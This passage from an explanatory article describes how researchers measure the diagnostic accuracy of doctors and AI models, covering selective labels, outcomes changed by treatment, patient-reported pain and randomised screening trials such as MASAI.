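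The researchers then ran the program alongside normal screening at 12 sites, without letting it influence decisions. They found that the new data differed from the old and that they needed to reset the cutoff. A program that does well on past cases therefore may not have the same true and false positive rates in future patients.

A final diagnosis from the patient's complete record can also serve as the outcome. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues used this approach in *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (*Science*, April 2026). They tested o1, a language model OpenAI released in December 2024, on 76 emergency department patients at a Boston hospital. At three points in each visit, o1 and two experienced internists received the same written notes and each listed up to five possible diagnoses. The table shows how often the list contained the right diagnosis or one very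 close to it.

| Point in the visit | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival, after a nurse's assessment | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| After the emergency doctor's examination | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

On arrival, o1 was correct for 51 patients and the better physician for 42. On admission, o1 was correct for 62 and the better physician for 60. The differences were not statistically significant.

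According to an earlier version of the paper, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024) by Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, two internists on the research team read each patient's entire record, including follow-up visits, and separately wrote down a final diagnosis. They settled their differences in person. They then graded the lists from 0 to 5 without being told who had written them, and a grade of 4 or 5 counted as correct.

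The answer key used later tests and visits that neither o1 nor the two competing physicians had seen, and it did not depend on the competitors' opinions. This largely avoids the circularity of scoring a program against the doctors it competes with. But the record still depends on the doctors who treated the patient. If none of them thought of an illness and nobody tested for it, it is probably missing from the final diagnosis, and a list that included it would get no credit for doing so. This is less likely for admitted patients than for those sent home, but the study included only admitted patients.

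The notes also contained the nurse's presumptive diagnosis on arrival and, later, the treating doctors' reasoning. By the time of admission, o1 and the physicians could both do well by repeating what the admitting doctor had written, which may explain why the gap between them almost closed. It doesn't explain o1's lead on arrival, since the physicians had the same nurse's notes.

The grading left some room for judgment, as the two graders agreed on only 54% of the lists before discussing their grades. Brodeur and colleagues consider the blinding successful because one grader could not tell the source of 83.6% of the lists and the other could not tell for 94.4%. However, the first grader identified the source correctly for 15.2% of the lists. If that is a share of all lists, as the figures suggest, more than nine in ten of his guesses were right. A grader who favoured one side could therefore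 have influenced the result slightly, though probably not enough to create a gap of nine patients.

The study also compared the model with two internists who read notes, not with the emergency doctors who examined the patients. Gustavo Carneiro of the University of Surrey makes this point in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, noting that the task was to give second opinions, not to make decisions in real time. Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield adds that the paper doesn't analyse which patients the model gets wrong. The study is good evidence that o1 could predict the hospital's eventual diagnosis from a nurse's notes better than two internists could. The emergency doctors had private information that neither the model nor the internists received, and nobody measured how well those doctors did.

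### When only some patients get the test

Cancers usually become apparent eventually, but a partly blocked artery may never be noticed without a test. In such cases the data contain outcomes only for the patients doctors chose to test, a problem known as selective labels. The untested patients may differ from the tested ones in ways the records don't show, because the doctor looked at them and decided they were fine.

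Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2022), in *Diagnosing Physician Error*, studied this problem in about 250,000 visits to the emergency department of a large American hospital, where doctors had to decide whom to test for a blocked coronary artery. They trained a model on the tested patients' records to predict whether a test would lead to a stent or bypass operation.

Showing that doctors test too many low-risk patients was fairly easy, because every tested patient has a result. On average, the tests cost about $90,000 for each year of life gained, which is acceptable by the usual American standards. For the tested patients with the lowest predicted risk, the cost was over $1 million.

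It is harder to show that doctors test too few high-risk patients. The model predicted high risk for some untested patients, but it was trained only on tested ones. Mullainathan and Obermeyer therefore looked at what happened next, and found that many of these untested patients soon had serious heart problems or died. They also compared shifts, because doctors test more patients on some shifts than on others and patients don't choose their shift. High-risk patients who arrived during high-testing shifts were less likely to die. If doctors had been leaving only safe patients untested, the additional tests would not have helped.

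A cutoff that is too low or too high cannot explain why the doctors tested both too many low-risk patients and too few high-risk ones. Mullainathan and Obermeyer conclude that the doctors misjudged risk, partly because they gave too much weight to typical symptoms such as chest pain. Unlike the comparison with the doctors' pooled point, this finding would still hold if the doctors agreed on a common cutoff.

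*Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill* (Chan, Gentzkow and Yu, 2022) uses a similar natural experiment to compare radiologists. It covers more than four million chest X-rays from emergency departments serving American veterans. Which radiologist read a given X-ray depended mostly on who was on duty. The records show whom each radiologist diagnosed with pneumonia. They also show a miss when a patient the radiologist had cleared was diagnosed with pneumonia within the next ten days. They don't show which of the diagnosed patients were actually healthy.

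Random assignment makes up for this gap. If two radiologists see similar patients, the same share S of each one's patients has pneumonia. A radiologist who diagnoses a share d and misses a share m (both as shares of all her patients) then has

TPR = 1 − m / S and FPR = (d + m − S) / (1 − S).

Suppose radiologist A diagnoses 9% of patients and misses 0.5%, while radiologist B diagnoses 12% and misses 1.5%. If 5% of patients have pneumonia, A has a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.05, and B has a TPR of 0.70 and an FPR of 0.09. These rates depend on S, the share of patients with pneumonia, which nobody knows exactly, but A is better on both for every possible S.

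Chan and colleagues found that radiologists who diagnosed pneumonia in more patients also missed more cases. If radiologists differed only in their cutoffs, those who diagnosed more would miss fewer. Moving a patient from a radiologist at the 10th percentile of diagnosis rates to one at the 90th would raise the chance of a diagnosis from 8.9% to 12.3%. Moving a patient from the 10th to the 90th percentile of miss rates would raise the chance of a missed pneumonia from 0.2% to 1.8%. They estimate that differences in skill explain 39% of the variation in diagnosis rates, and that less skilled radiologists sensibly use lower cutoffs because they know they might overlook something. Requiring all radiologists to use the same cutoff could therefore do harm.

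### Misjudged risks or different cutoffs

A doctor may also have good reasons to use different cutoffs for different patients, such as reluctance to alarm older couples. Rambachan (2024), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, showed when a researcher can rule this out as an explanation for the doctor's decisions, even if some outcomes are missing.

Suppose two emergency department doctors see similar patients, and each sees 1,000 with chest pain and 1,000 with less typical symptoms. The table shows how many patients each doctor tests and how many blockages the tests find.

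| Patients | Doctor A tests | Doctor A finds | Doctor B tests | Doctor B finds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest pain | 400 | 8 | 400 | 8 |
| Less typical symptoms | 100 | 20 | 300 | 50 |

Doctor B's results show that at least 50 of every 1,000 patients with less typical symptoms have a blockage. Doctor A found only 20 per 1,000, so at least 30 of the 900 she did not test, or 3.3%, had one. Only 2% of the chest-pain patients she tested had a blockage. If she judged risks correctly and used one cutoff, she would have tested exactly the patients whose risk was above it. The cutoff would then have to be at most 2% and at least 3.3%, which is impossible.

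Doctor A must therefore either misjudge risks or use a lower cutoff for patients with chest pain. The researcher cannot tell from the data which explanation is right, so she has to specify in advance which features might reasonably change the cutoff. If age is on the list and chest pain is not, she compares patients of the same age, and a contradiction like this one proves that the doctor misjudges risks, provided the list is right. The doctor's private information cannot explain the contradiction, because the argument holds however much the doctor knows about each patient.

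Rambachan applied the method to New York bail decisions like those in the study of the predicted judge. Nobody can observe how a detained defendant would have behaved if released, but some judges are more lenient than others, and he used their decisions to put bounds on the missing outcomes. He estimates that at least 20% of the judges made systematic mistakes in predicting who would misbehave. The figure is a minimum because the bounds are wide, so the method can miss a judge's mistakes.

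### When the diagnosis changes the outcome

Complete outcome data can still mislead, because a doctor who recognises an illness usually treats it. Suppose 100 patients have identical records, and 40 of them would get seriously worse without treatment. A good doctor treats 30 of these 40 and 10 of the other 60, so her true TPR is 0.75 and her FPR is 0.17. The treatment prevents the decline in four out of five cases, so 6 of the 40 treated patients get worse, as do 10 of the 60 untreated ones.

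If a researcher takes "became worse" as the outcome, 16 patients count as ill, and the doctor identified 6 of them. Her TPR is then 0.38 and her FPR is 34/84 = 0.40, slightly worse than guessing. A program that flagged only the 10 patients she overlooked would have a TPR of 0.63 and an FPR of 0, although it would have left 30 of the 40 patients in danger untreated. The doctor scores worse as the treatment becomes more effective, because each patient it keeps from getting worse counts as a false positive.

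A model trained on such outcomes also learns the wrong risks. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes models that learned from hospital records that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of dying. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the hospital sent these patients straight to intensive care, where they did well. Using such a model to decide whom to send home would have put patients with asthma at risk.

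The comparison needs an outcome that was fixed before anybody acted on the diagnosis, such as the result of a biopsy or blood culture taken at the time. More follow-up doesn't help, because the records cannot show what would have happened without the treatment. When no test can supply such an outcome, as with a forecast that a patient will deteriorate, only an experiment can separate the doctor's foresight from the effect of her treatment.

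### Asking the patient

Patients can report some things that no laboratory test can measure, such as pain. *An algorithmic approach to reducing unexplained pain disparities* (Pierson, Cutler and colleagues, 2021) uses patients' reports of pain to study knee osteoarthritis. Black patients tend to report more pain than white patients whose X-rays radiologists have graded as equally severe. The additional pain may come from outside the knee, for example from stress, or the radiologists' grades may miss something inside it.

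The researchers trained a neural network on knee X-rays from an American study of about 4,000 people to predict the pain each patient reported, rather than the radiologist's grade. The radiologists' severity grades accounted for 9% of the racial gap in pain, and the network's predictions accounted for 43%. Results were similar for patients with lower incomes and less education.

A network trained to copy the grades could hardly have found this, because any departure from the grades would have counted as an error. Doctors use the severity seen on an X-ray to help decide who gets a new knee, so if the grades miss a source of pain, some patients may not get an operation they need.

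The study shows that the network predicts pain better than the grades do. Pain is not the same as joint damage, though, so it doesn't show which of them describes the arthritis better. An image may also contain clues about who the patient is, such as the type of X-ray machine used at a particular clinic. A network could then predict more pain for groups that report more pain without detecting anything in the knee. Comparing a patient's two knees would be a good check, since the person is the same and the images usually come from the same machine.

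### Randomised trials

A randomised trial avoids most of these problems. Researchers randomly assign patients to each kind of diagnosis, so the groups contain about the same number of ill people. They can then compare the groups' outcomes without knowing which of the healthy-looking patients were ill, and the effects of treatment are part of what they want to measure.

The largest completed trial of this kind is MASAI, a Swedish breast-screening trial with 105,934 women. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report its final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. In one group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is standard. In the other, a program determined whether one or two radiologists should read it and marked suspicious areas for them.

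The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years. They are a good measure of what screening missed, because a woman who finds a lump will go to a doctor regardless of how her last mammogram was read.

| | With AI support | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
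| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The ratio of the two interval cancer rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had decided in advance to accept AI support if it could not plausibly raise the rate by more than 20%, so it passed narrowly. The trial doesn't prove that AI support reduces interval cancers.

The gain in sensitivity was statistically significant. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. The published rates imply roughly 340 cancers found at screening and 82 interval cancers with AI support, compared with 260 and 93 without it. Screening with AI found about 80 more cancers, but only 11 fewer interval cancers appeared afterwards. Some of the remaining extra cancers would probably have been found at the next screening, when they might have been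 harder to treat. Others may have grown so slowly that they would never have caused harm, and finding those exposes women to treatment they don't need. The trial's results don't yet show how many cancers are of each kind, and chance may account for part of the difference.

The trial also did not compare a program with doctors, because radiologists made the decisions in both groups. It showed that radiologists can work at least as well with the program's help as in pairs. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of studies from 2015 to 2025, concludes that the evidence for replacing radiologists altogether "has not been produced". It also notes that only one randomised trial, in one country and with one AI system, has shown an increase in cancer detection, and that no trial has yet reported on deaths.

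A trial could compare a model and doctors directly by randomising only the patients on whom they disagree. The others would get the same treatment either way, so including them would add cost without showing which side is better. Cardoso, van 't Veer and colleagues (2016) used this design in *70-Gene Signature as an Aid to Treatment Decisions in Early-Stage Breast Cancer* to compare a genetic test with the usual clinical criteria for chemotherapy, choosing at random which to follow when the two disagreed. Among women with a high clinical but low genetic risk who were assigned to go without chemotherapy, about 95% survived the next five years without the cancer spreading to distant organs, around 1.5 percentage points fewer than among those assigned to have it. Doctors will agree to such a trial only if they are unsure who is right, because few would leave a patient untreated on a program's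 advice if they were convinced that she was ill.

Adding a test is easier than withholding a treatment. *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) reports on ScreenTrustMRI, a trial of women whose mammograms looked normal to radiologists but whom a program rated as high-risk. Those who had an additional MRI scan had less than a fifth the rate of "early detection failure" of those who didn't. The result is useful for screening, but it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from the program's selection of women, because MRI finds cancers that mammograms miss in any group of women. A fair test of the program's ranking would also scan some women it rated as low-risk.

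Trials have to be very large when the outcome is rare. A trial would need about 590,000 women in each group, eleven times as many as MASAI had, for an 80% chance of detecting a difference as small as 1.55 versus 1.76 interval cancers per 1,000 women. England launched a trial in November 2026 that is due to include nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). English women wait longer between mammograms than Swedish women, so they will have more interval cancers, and a somewhat smaller trial could detect the same relative difference.
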